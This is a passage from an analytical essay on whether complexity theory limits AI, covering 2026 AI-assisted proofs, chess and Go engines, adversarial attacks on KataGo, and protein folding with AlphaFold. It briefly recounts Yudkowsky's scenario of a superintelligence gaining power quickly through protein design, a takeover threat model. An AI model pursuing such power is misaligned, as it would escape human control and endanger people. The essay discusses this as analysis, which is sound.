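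They argue that in each case a program searched by brute force, and that the question suited this method because a single example could settle it. By contrast, a search could refute the Riemann hypothesis by finding one counterexample, but it could never prove the hypothesis by checking every case.

They say that machines settling a famous problem "may still be a long way off", not that it will never happen. They also expect AI to become more important for calculating, checking proofs and suggesting conjectures. They concede that the questions mathematicians choose to study may be easier than arbitrary statements, and say that no one has a systematic theory of this.

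This concession seems to undermine premise 1. Complexity theory applies even less to a single yes-or-no question than to the ordinary Rubik's Cube, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it immediately. The fact that provability is undecidable in general therefore gives no information about how hard the Riemann hypothesis is to prove.

### The Navier–Stokes search

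The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it doesn't. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and the speed of a shrinking vortex grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem statement allows such a force.

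OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its system found the proof. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other questions. It assigned separate groups of agents, copies of the model that could run code and exchange messages, to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes statement. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the start. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

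The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens (word fragments). Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported figure of $15 million.

The result is probably correct, but its written proof is in doubt. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found they don't match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Nobody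 outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared later that month.

On 6 October, OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* (2026) noted in November that confirming the October results could take time.

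### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion and is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a trillion can't be more than about 1.1 million, and it never grows much faster than the square root of the number. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros control the error. It says that all the zeros have real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed this for trillions of zeros in 2021, but there are infinitely many.

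Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, the same day as the second Navier–Stokes claim. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, and he released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. The formal statement matches the one already in Mathlib, which human mathematicians described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge couldn't have chosen an easier version. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's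 *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

It would be very surprising if the proof were wrong. But *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that no journal had published a complete account for human readers by December. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who considers the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says no human understands it yet.

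The approach came from a version of the problem that mathematicians solved long ago, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The classic argument for that version relies on a function that vanishes several times over at the same points. This "multiplicity" has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) relays Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the missing ingredient, a long chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift is a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another, and each lift in the chain takes the place of one multiplicity. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he wrote that his summary of them "might make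 zero sense".

None of this affects Dean and Naibo's theorems, but their forecast was wrong within about two years. The Riemann hypothesis was supposed to be beyond brute force because it covers infinitely many cases, but the proof is finite, and searching for a proof means searching for a single example. Dean and Naibo had noted this way around their argument but expected it to be very difficult in practice. The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge found with Claude in July, fits their pattern better, since one counterexample is enough. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof.

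### Attempts that failed

Failures are harder to count than successes, but at least two attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis preceded the November proof. Anthropic asked Claude to prove it in the summer, and Claude failed but improved a related result. OpenAI's September run also included the hypothesis until the company moved the agents to Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI's run settled one of the six Millennium problems that were open when it began. One in six isn't a fair success rate, because the other five lost their agents partway through. About 170 billion of the run's 300 billion tokens went to questions other than Navier–Stokes, including the successful work on fluids without viscosity. Calculating a rate from the 722 manuscripts would require the number of problems the model tried. Measuring a success rate properly would require fixing the list of problems and the budget in advance and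 publishing every outcome.

### Insight, guided search or well-chosen problems

These systems can't have succeeded by exhaustive search. The whole Navier–Stokes effort produced about 10¹¹ tokens, which is negligible next to the 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possible strings of 1,000 symbols. Dean and Naibo use "brute force" more broadly, to mean general methods that generate and test more candidates than a person could survey. OpenAI's run might qualify, but a method can meet this definition and still use a great deal of good judgement about what to try. FunSearch tested a few million programs on a problem with more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets of points, and Dean and Naibo ask why such a small sample was enough and whether it was luck.

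Luck seems a poor explanation for the 2026 proofs. The model must have proposed useful steps far more often than chance would allow, and sharing ideas between groups and checking the results multiplied the benefit. Thousands of competent agents may be able to find in a week a proof that would take a small community of specialists many years. Work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, provides some evidence for this. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists have since confirmed that the Lean statement fits the problem, though they don't claim to understand the full written proof. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and the physicist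 Edward Witten believes that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s.

The Riemann proof is the best candidate for insight. Dean and Naibo list analogies and ideas from unrelated fields as typical of proofs that don't use brute force, and the chain of theta lifts seems to be an example. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Tao, who said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect it to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. It is hard to judge whether the proof contains anything that new until people can read it. Alpöge chose the setting, so the insight wasn't all Claude's.

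The choice of problems must also explain part of the record. The Navier–Stokes results followed a programme for constructing such breakdowns that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pursued for several years. Mathematicians are still examining a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the proof holds up, the problem was within human reach in 2026 and was a weaker test of superhuman ability than its reputation suggests. Witten sees no groundwork like Balaban's for the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the "mass gap", and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

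But selection can't explain the timing. People had been free to choose among the same problems for decades, yet several were solved within six months of one another. The most likely explanation is that the new systems combine good learned judgement with far more labour than any human team could supply, and that this was enough for problems where people had already found a promising direction. It may not be enough for problems where no one has found one.

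How far this can go depends on how many theorems people care about have proofs of manageable length. Complexity theory doesn't give that number, but the length we can manage has clearly increased. A mathematician can work through Tao's thirty pages. Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines, which one of the independent checkers accepted in just over three minutes.

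## Chess and Go

Board games are good for measuring what learned judgement contributes, because researchers can switch off a program's search and see how well it plays. Chess and Go programs have far surpassed people, although theorists have proved that both games are hard in a stronger sense than 3-SAT.

### Hardness on boards of every size

As with Rubik's Cube, complexity theory applies to chess and Go only if the board can grow. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in n×n chess is EXPTIME-complete. John Robson showed the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. EXPTIME contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in 2^(n^k) steps for a fixed k, and the EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of these. Because some problems in EXPTIME are provably outside P, no polynomial-time algorithm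 can exist for either game, whether or not P = NP.

Games can be harder than puzzles because the opponent also chooses moves. A list of moves proves that a scrambled cube has a solution, but proving a forced win requires an answer to every reply the opponent could make at every turn. The length of a game can also grow exponentially with the size of the board.

These results don't establish how hard it is to solve chess on the 8×8 board or Go on the 19×19 board, since a big enough table could solve any finite game, including the ordinary Rubik's Cube. Checkers on n×n boards is also EXPTIME-complete, yet Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved the ordinary 8×8 game in 2007, showing that it is a draw with perfect play on both sides.

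The obstacle to solving chess or Go with a complete table is the number of positions it would have to cover. Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer that erased one bit per position at Landauer's minimum energy would need roughly 15,000 years of the world's electricity to go through them. In Go, each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷² arrangements. About 1.2% of these are legal, which is still far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimates the universe could have performed.

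No one has found a cleverer method than exhaustive search for playing chess or Go perfectly. Chess programs do have perfect tables for positions with up to seven pieces, which programmers built by working backwards from the end of the game.

### How AlphaGo Zero looks ahead

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from nothing but the rules and games against itself. It has a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses both outputs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe one round of this search, called a simulation:

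1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same in the next position, and so on. A move's score is its average result in earlier simulations plus a bonus.
2. The bonus is proportional to the network's probability for the move, divided by one plus the number of times the search has already tried it.
3. When the program reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it.
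4. The program includes this evaluation in the average of every move on the path.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, and both have the same average result. After five visits to A and none to B, A's bonus is proportional to 0.6/6 and B's to 0.1/1. These are equal, so the search is due to try B. If B turns out well, its average rises and the search returns to it more often. When the search ends, the program favours the moves it has visited most.

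During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. That is far fewer than the 361 · 360 = 129,960 ways to play just the first two moves on an empty board. The search can look many moves ahead only because it uses the network's predictions to ignore almost all possible continuations.

The program also uses the search to train the network. After the games, it adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the share of visits each move received, and its estimate is closer to the actual result. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so training on those choices improves the network, which makes the next search stronger.

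After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, but the formula is unreliable for gaps this large.

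### Chess without look-ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to remove search from play. They used Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million online games. The 15.3 billion estimates took 50 milliseconds each, which adds up to about 24 years of computing on a single processor. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict these estimates. During play, the network scores every legal move, and the program picks the move with the highest score.

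In blitz games against people on the website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level there. Against other programs it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost positions while programs play on; people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and other programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

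The program did get a little help from search. The network gives a win in three moves and a win in five the same score, a 100% chance of winning, so the program sometimes made aimless moves in won positions. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also scored them above 99%, played the move Stockfish ranked highest.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, object to the word "grandmaster" because the evidence comes from online blitz, where ratings are well above those in over-the-board chess. No one has tested these networks at classical time limits. The only other result against a human that they found is a five-game exhibition, in which a related network beat a player rated about 2100 by 5–0, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). "Master" seems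 fairer for now, and that level of play is still remarkable for a program that barely looks ahead.

Later networks are stronger and need less computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report a rating of 2466 on a scale where the 2024 network has 2299. When their network chooses a move in a single evaluation, without scoring each legal move separately, it has a rating of 2374 and uses about one fifty-sixth of the 2024 network's computation. The main improvement is a design that takes account of how chess pieces move.

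Miłosz and colleagues trained a network of this type further by having it play itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved most at tactics but lost about 260 rating points. When the original network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time, so a short search would often have had the right move among its first candidates.

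Search still adds a lot to every system for which there are figures:

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| ChessLFM (chess) | 1,687 | 2,001 |

AlphaZero is AlphaGo Zero's successor, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on it. Only the AlphaZero and Leela rows share a rating scale. Both come from Ruoss and colleagues, who limited the programs to 400 simulations per move. *CHSM8* (2026) gives the ChessLFM figures and notes that search made the program about 30 times slower. The strongest engines all search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, on another scale. Better judgement helps these engines too. Monroe and colleagues' network added over 100 points to Leela's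 rating with search, and Leela then beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

### Moving the search into training

These programs need little or no search during a game because so much searching happened beforehand. If an average game lasts 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's first three days of training involved about 1.6 trillion simulations. The network compresses their results into a function that a computer can evaluate in milliseconds. Similarly, Korf's 1982 Rubik's Cube program searched for 15 minutes to fill a table of macros and then solved any cube without further search.

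Korf's table was exact, however, because where a turn of the cube sends one piece doesn't depend on the other pieces. Chess lacks this structure, and a network can only approximate. The 2024 chess network was trained on about 57 Stockfish estimates for every parameter, far too many to store, so it had to learn patterns that also hold in new positions. It needed those patterns because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

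Compressing Stockfish's search into a network loses playing strength. In a tournament among the programs, Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move had a rating of 2711, against 2299 for the network that had learned from it. By the rating formula, the network would score only about 9% against Stockfish, which doesn't play perfectly either. The hardness theorems concern perfect play in every position, so even if they applied to the ordinary board, they wouldn't rule out networks like these, which imitate a limited search.

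"Without search" may also be too strong. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that a Leela network represents future moves internally, so some look-ahead may happen within a single evaluation. That look-ahead would be limited to a fixed number of steps, while an ordinary search can continue as long as the clock allows.

Some knowledge is harder to compress than the rest. A ladder in Go is a chase in which one player threatens capture move after move, sometimes across the whole board. People learn ladders as beginners, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. When the board can be any size, predicting the outcome of a ladder is very hard in the worst case. People predict it by reading out the sequence move by move, which is a small search.

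### Opponents that look for the weak spots

Ratings measure average results against ordinary opponents. An opponent who looks for a program's worst positions can get very different results. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

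The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but the attacker itself loses to amateurs. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help, and the attack also worked on other Go programs that the attacker had not played against in training.

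More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. With 10 million simulations per move, it still lost 72% of the games. The search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so if the network evaluates a doomed ring as safe, the same error appears throughout the search tree. The search can correct the error only by going deep enough to reach the capture.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair this. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. The researchers also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and the defender learned to cope with it. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the old type was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each defender:

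| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers, so they don't show exactly how much each defence helped. The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against a defender using 512 simulations won only 4% when the defender used 4,096. Each defender also learned to beat the attacks it had trained on. But most of the new attacks that worked were variations on the ring, with a different size or a different group inside, and they look like the same trick to a person. These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, and later versions may do better.

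Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself has no opponent to exploit a weakness they all share, so the positions that would expose it rarely come up in training. The 2024 chess network has a similar problem with unfamiliar positions, although it didn't learn by self-play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that its play drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces.

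### Beating people without perfect play

Myhrvold mentioned chess and Go programs as AI's most impressive successes in the same passage where he argued that some mathematics would stay too hard for computers. Gwern points out that these games are hard in the same way that was supposed to keep mathematics beyond computers. Neither people nor programs play perfectly, and to win, a program only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponent.

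No one knows how far the best programs are from perfect play. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) discusses comparing AlphaZero with known cases of perfect play, but for chess those are mostly endgames with very few pieces. Go might allow a much stronger player than today's programs, while the best chess engines may already be close to being able to force a draw against any opponent.

Both games are also unusually well suited to doing search during training instead of during play. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of practice games quickly, and the result of each game is clear. Where practice takes a lot of time or resources, or success is hard to judge, an AI might not develop such good judgement in advance, even if the problem is no harder in theory.

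KataGo's defeats are good evidence that a learned shortcut can be superhuman on average and still fail in positions unlike those it was trained on. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because KataGo's network does not change when it loses. An amateur who has seen the ring trick can avoid it in the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving Go programs a similar ability by updating them while an attacker is searching for a weakness, but they did not test this.

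## Protein folding and the design of molecules

Learned judgement can also replace search in science, most famously in predicting the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. A gene sets their order, and many chains fold by themselves into one particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order cheaply, but measuring the shape takes expensive experiments, so for decades they tried to calculate it. The number of possible shapes is enormous, and theorists have proved that finding the best one is NP-hard even in very simple models. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 still predicted most shapes accurately in 2020.

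### Levinthal's calculation

In *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) considered a chain of 150 amino acids whose backbone can rotate at 300 places. Allowing ten positions for each rotation gives his figure of 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. Real proteins fold within seconds, and he estimated that a chain could try at most about 10⁸ shapes in that time.

The time a full search would take depends heavily on how many positions each amino acid can have. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, allow each of 100 amino acids only two positions. At a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) per shape, the search would take about 40 billion years. Karplus (1997) uses 10⁷⁰ shapes for a chain of the same length and gets about 10⁵² years. Measured folding times range from microseconds to hours, according to *Life in Phases*.

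Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. He suggested that nearby amino acids quickly form stable local structures, which guide the rest of the chain. He also doubted that the final shape must have the lowest possible energy, since it only has to be stable enough to survive in a cell. In his experiments, an enzyme assembled fastest at 37°C but, once formed, stayed intact up to 90°C. A mutant version assembled only below 37°C but was then just as stable. This shows that the route matters, although the slow step in these experiments was two chains joining rather than a single chain folding.

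### Folding on a grid

Theorists study the problem mathematically with the HP model, which has only two kinds of amino acid, H (which avoids water) and P (which doesn't). The chain lies on a square grid, with at most one amino acid per point. The best fold has the most contacts, meaning pairs of H's that are neighbors on the grid but not along the chain.

*What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the chain HPPH as the simplest interesting example. Not counting rotations and reflections, it has five possible shapes, and only the U-shape brings the two H's together. A chain of 100 has roughly 10⁴² shapes.

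Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete on the square grid in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998). They started from the problem of finding a round tour through a network and labelled its points with strings of zeros and ones, as Demaine, Eisenstat and Rudoy later did for Rubik's Cube. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved it for the cubic grid the same year.

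A fast constructive method can still find a fairly good fold. If the squares of the grid are coloured like a chessboard, neighbours in the chain always lie on opposite colours, so an H in an odd position can touch only H's in even positions. It has at most two contacts (three at the ends of the chain), because its neighbours in the chain take up two of the four places around it. With 20 H's in odd positions and 30 in even positions, there can be at most about 40 contacts. The method bends the chain into a hairpin, with at least half of the odd H's on one side and at least half of the even ones on the other. It then lines these up to face each other, which gives 10 contacts, a quarter of the maximum. Hart describes methods of this kind in *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal*, and the fraction in the title is the guarantee for the cubic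 grid. This is little help in predicting shapes, because a fold with three eighths of the maximum number of contacts may look nothing like the best one.

### Why real proteins fold quickly

A protein chain doesn't have to find its folded shape by pure luck, which is part of the answer to Levinthal's puzzle. In *Levinthal's paradox*, Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) showed in a simple model that a small energy penalty for locally wrong positions reduces the search to a realistic time. Suppose each of 100 links has one right position and two wrong ones. If all three are equally likely, the whole chain is right about once in 5 × 10⁴⁷ tries. A penalty of twice the energy of thermal motion makes each wrong position about seven times less likely than the right one. Each link is then right 79% of the time, and the whole chain is right about once in 25 billion tries. At a picosecond per try, that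 takes about a fortieth of a second.

*Protein Structure Prediction*, a 2023 review, describes computer simulations of a 27-bead chain on a cubic grid that support the same conclusion. The chain first collapsed into a loose ball, then searched slowly until it reached one of a set of halfway shapes, from which it folded fast. The collapse narrows the search because a chain has far fewer compact shapes than open ones.

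Ivankov and Finkelstein think that a steady pull towards the right shape can't fully explain folding, because proteins also fold when the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. In their account, folding resembles the freezing of a liquid. A small folded nucleus forms and grows as more of the chain joins it. Each amino acid that joins loses freedom of movement but gains attraction from its new neighbours. These two effects nearly cancel, except at the boundary of the nucleus, where some neighbours are still missing. The energy barrier is therefore proportional to the area of the boundary, which grows as L^(2/3) for a chain of L amino acids.

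This gives a folding time of roughly 10 nanoseconds times e^(c · L^(2/3)), where c ranges from 0.5 for simple shapes to 1.5 for shapes with many loops. The last column shows an exhaustive search with two positions per amino acid.

| Amino acids | Simple shape | Complicated shape | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 microseconds | 7 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 100 | 0.5 milliseconds | 12.5 days | 40 billion years |
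| 200 | 0.3 seconds | 6 million years | 5 × 10⁴⁰ years |
| 500 | 5.5 days | 3 × 10²⁵ years | 10¹³¹ years |

In a cell the folded state is usually more stable than the unfolded one, which can shorten these times by a factor of up to 100,000. Chains of fewer than about 80 to 100 amino acids then reach their lowest-energy shape within minutes, whatever that shape is. So Levinthal's doubt that proteins reach their lowest-energy shape seems to have been wrong for small proteins. Larger proteins usually consist of several parts, called domains, that fold more or less separately. Biologists haven't observed single compact domains that are too large or too complicated to fold in time.

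In complexity theory terms, the folding time is subexponential. Networks that can be drawn without crossing links allow subexponential algorithms for a similar reason, since removing a small set of points splits them into separate parts.

This is consistent with the NP-hardness proofs, which concern finding the best shape for every possible sequence. Organisms need to fold only the sequences they use, and evolution removes most of those that fold badly. Levinthal thought that a random sequence would probably have no unique shape. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion random chains of 80 amino acids for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four unrelated families and estimated that about one chain in 10¹¹ binds ATP. The proportion that folds may be higher, because a chain can have a stable shape without binding ATP.

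A protein may need help to reach its working shape when that shape isn't the most stable one. The bacterial enzyme alpha-lytic protease would take about 1,800 years to fold by itself, and its unfolded state is more stable than its working shape. The cell makes it with an extra segment that speeds up the folding and is later destroyed. The huge energy barrier that makes unaided folding so slow then keeps the enzyme from unfolding. Proteins like this one fit Levinthal's view of folding well. Aaronson makes a related point about soap films that join a set of pegs. With enough pegs, the film often settles into a network longer than the shortest one and stays there, although some people have claimed that soap films solve the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest network.

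NP-hardness describes a problem over all its possible inputs, so protein folding could be NP-hard even if the proteins that occur in nature are easy cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky overlooked this when he argued that folding can't be NP-hard because nothing in nature is known to solve NP-hard problems. In the same discussion he made a better argument, based on cryptographic hash functions, in which changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole output. If folding worked like that, a single mutation would produce an unrelated shape, and evolution couldn't improve a protein step by step. Similar sequences must therefore often have similar shapes, and a learning system can use this.

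### AlphaFold 2 and the prediction from 2008

In a book chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence might gain power quickly. It would first learn to understand protein folding well enough to write DNA for proteins with chosen functions. He recalls that critics asked how anyone could know the problem was solvable, and he now cites AlphaFold 2 in response.

He deserves credit for this, but his prediction differs from the result. By his own account, he argued only that a superintelligence could predict the structures of proteins chosen to be predictable. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of natural proteins and is far from superintelligent, so he was too cautious. But as he acknowledges, it doesn't design proteins to perform a desired function, and his scenario required that ability.

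AlphaFold 2's breakthrough came in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is the percentage of amino acids placed close to their measured positions, averaged over four distance limits from 1 to 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4 overall and 87 in the hardest category, where its predecessor had scored about 60 two years earlier. Its backbone positions were typically off by about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

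Much of the information came from related sequences in other species. Suppose position 12 of a protein carries a positive charge and position 47 a negative one in half of the species, and the charges are the other way round in the rest:

| Species | Position 12 | Position 47 |
|---|---|---|
| A | + | − |
| B | + | − |
| C | − | + |
| D | − | + |

If the two positions changed independently, some species should have two positive or two negative charges there. None do, which suggests that the positions touch in the folded protein, where like charges would repel each other. With hundreds of sequences, many such pairs can be distinguished from coincidence.

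AlphaFold 2 starts with the related sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. It repeatedly updates each using information from the other. It also compares the entries in threes, because if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. The last part of the network places the amino acids in space, and the program feeds the result back in for further passes. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 measured structures. Its accuracy falls sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives.

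Networks that read a single sequence don't need the list of relatives, but they are less accurate. Meta's ESMFold, published in 2023, scored 0.68 out of 1 on the CASP14 proteins, while AlphaFold 2 scored 0.85. ESMFold had learned from millions of natural sequences, so it still relied indirectly on the evolutionary record.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On a standard test, it placed about three quarters of the small molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions. In the 2024 round of CASP, the assessors found no single domain whose overall shape the entrants had missed. Large complexes, RNA and proteins that switch between several shapes were still much harder to predict. These programs predict a protein's final shape but don't show how the chain reaches it, so they don't answer Levinthal's original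 question.

### Whether AlphaFold solved only the easy cases

Some critics reply to Yudkowsky that AlphaFold didn't solve the folding problem. Evolution had already selected a tiny, regular set of sequences that fold well, and laboratories had spent fifty years measuring examples. The trained network contains the results of this work. Complexity theorists call such stored help "advice", and a program with enough of it can quickly solve problems that would otherwise be slow. In chess, the search moved into training, while for protein folding much of it took place in evolution and in laboratories. On this view, a program like AlphaFold must fail on sequences unlike those that evolution selected.

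The critics are right about where AlphaFold's information came from, and its success is not evidence that NP-hard problems are easy. Designed proteins have no evolutionary history, so they can be used to test the claim that AlphaFold must fail elsewhere.

In 2021, Ivan Anishchenko and colleagues at the University of Washington began with random amino acid sequences and a network that predicts protein structures. The predictions were blurred at first because the sequences had no clear shape. A program then changed one amino acid at a time and usually kept the changes that made the prediction sharper. The researchers made 129 of the resulting proteins in bacteria, and 27 were well behaved and gave measurements consistent with the predicted shapes. The researchers determined the exact structures of three, which all closely matched the predictions. The sequences bore little resemblance to those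 of any natural protein.

So the network had learned something that holds beyond proteins that evolved. But the program had selected sequences on which the network was confident, so the result doesn't show how well the network would do on sequences chosen to make it fail.

Other tests support the critics. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the pocket where a small molecule binds to a protein, so that the molecule should no longer bind there. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often put it in the same place anyway, even after the researchers had removed the side groups that held it. The programs seem to have memorized that this kind of protein binds this kind of molecule there, without learning all of the physics involved. These networks can handle some proteins not found in nature, but far from all possible proteins.

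### Why design can be easier than prediction

Designing a protein means finding a sequence that folds into a target shape. This is the reverse of predicting a shape from a sequence, and reversing a problem can make it much harder, just as factoring a number is harder than multiplying its factors. Having many right answers makes protein design easier. There are about 10¹³⁰ sequences of 100 amino acids, so even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ folded into the target shape, about 10³⁰ sequences would work.

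The designer can also skip any candidate whose structure is hard to predict. Suppose a program can predict the structure of only one sequence in a hundred, but can identify which ones those are. It will usually fail on a natural protein that a biologist wants to study, but a designer can generate a few thousand candidates and keep the few dozen it can predict.

In the HP model, finding the best fold of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard. But in *Long Proteins with Unique Optimal Foldings in the H-P Model*, Aichholzer, Bremner and colleagues construct arbitrarily long chains that provably have exactly one best fold, which is known from the construction without a search.

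If Ivankov and Finkelstein's theory is right, real protein chains of fewer than about 100 amino acids can reach their intended shape in time, so a designer can concentrate on making that shape much more stable than the alternatives. Brian Kuhlman and colleagues had already done this in 2003 with Top7, a 93-amino-acid protein with a shape no one had seen in nature. Its measured structure differed from the design by only about 1.2 ångströms.

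A typical recent method has four steps:

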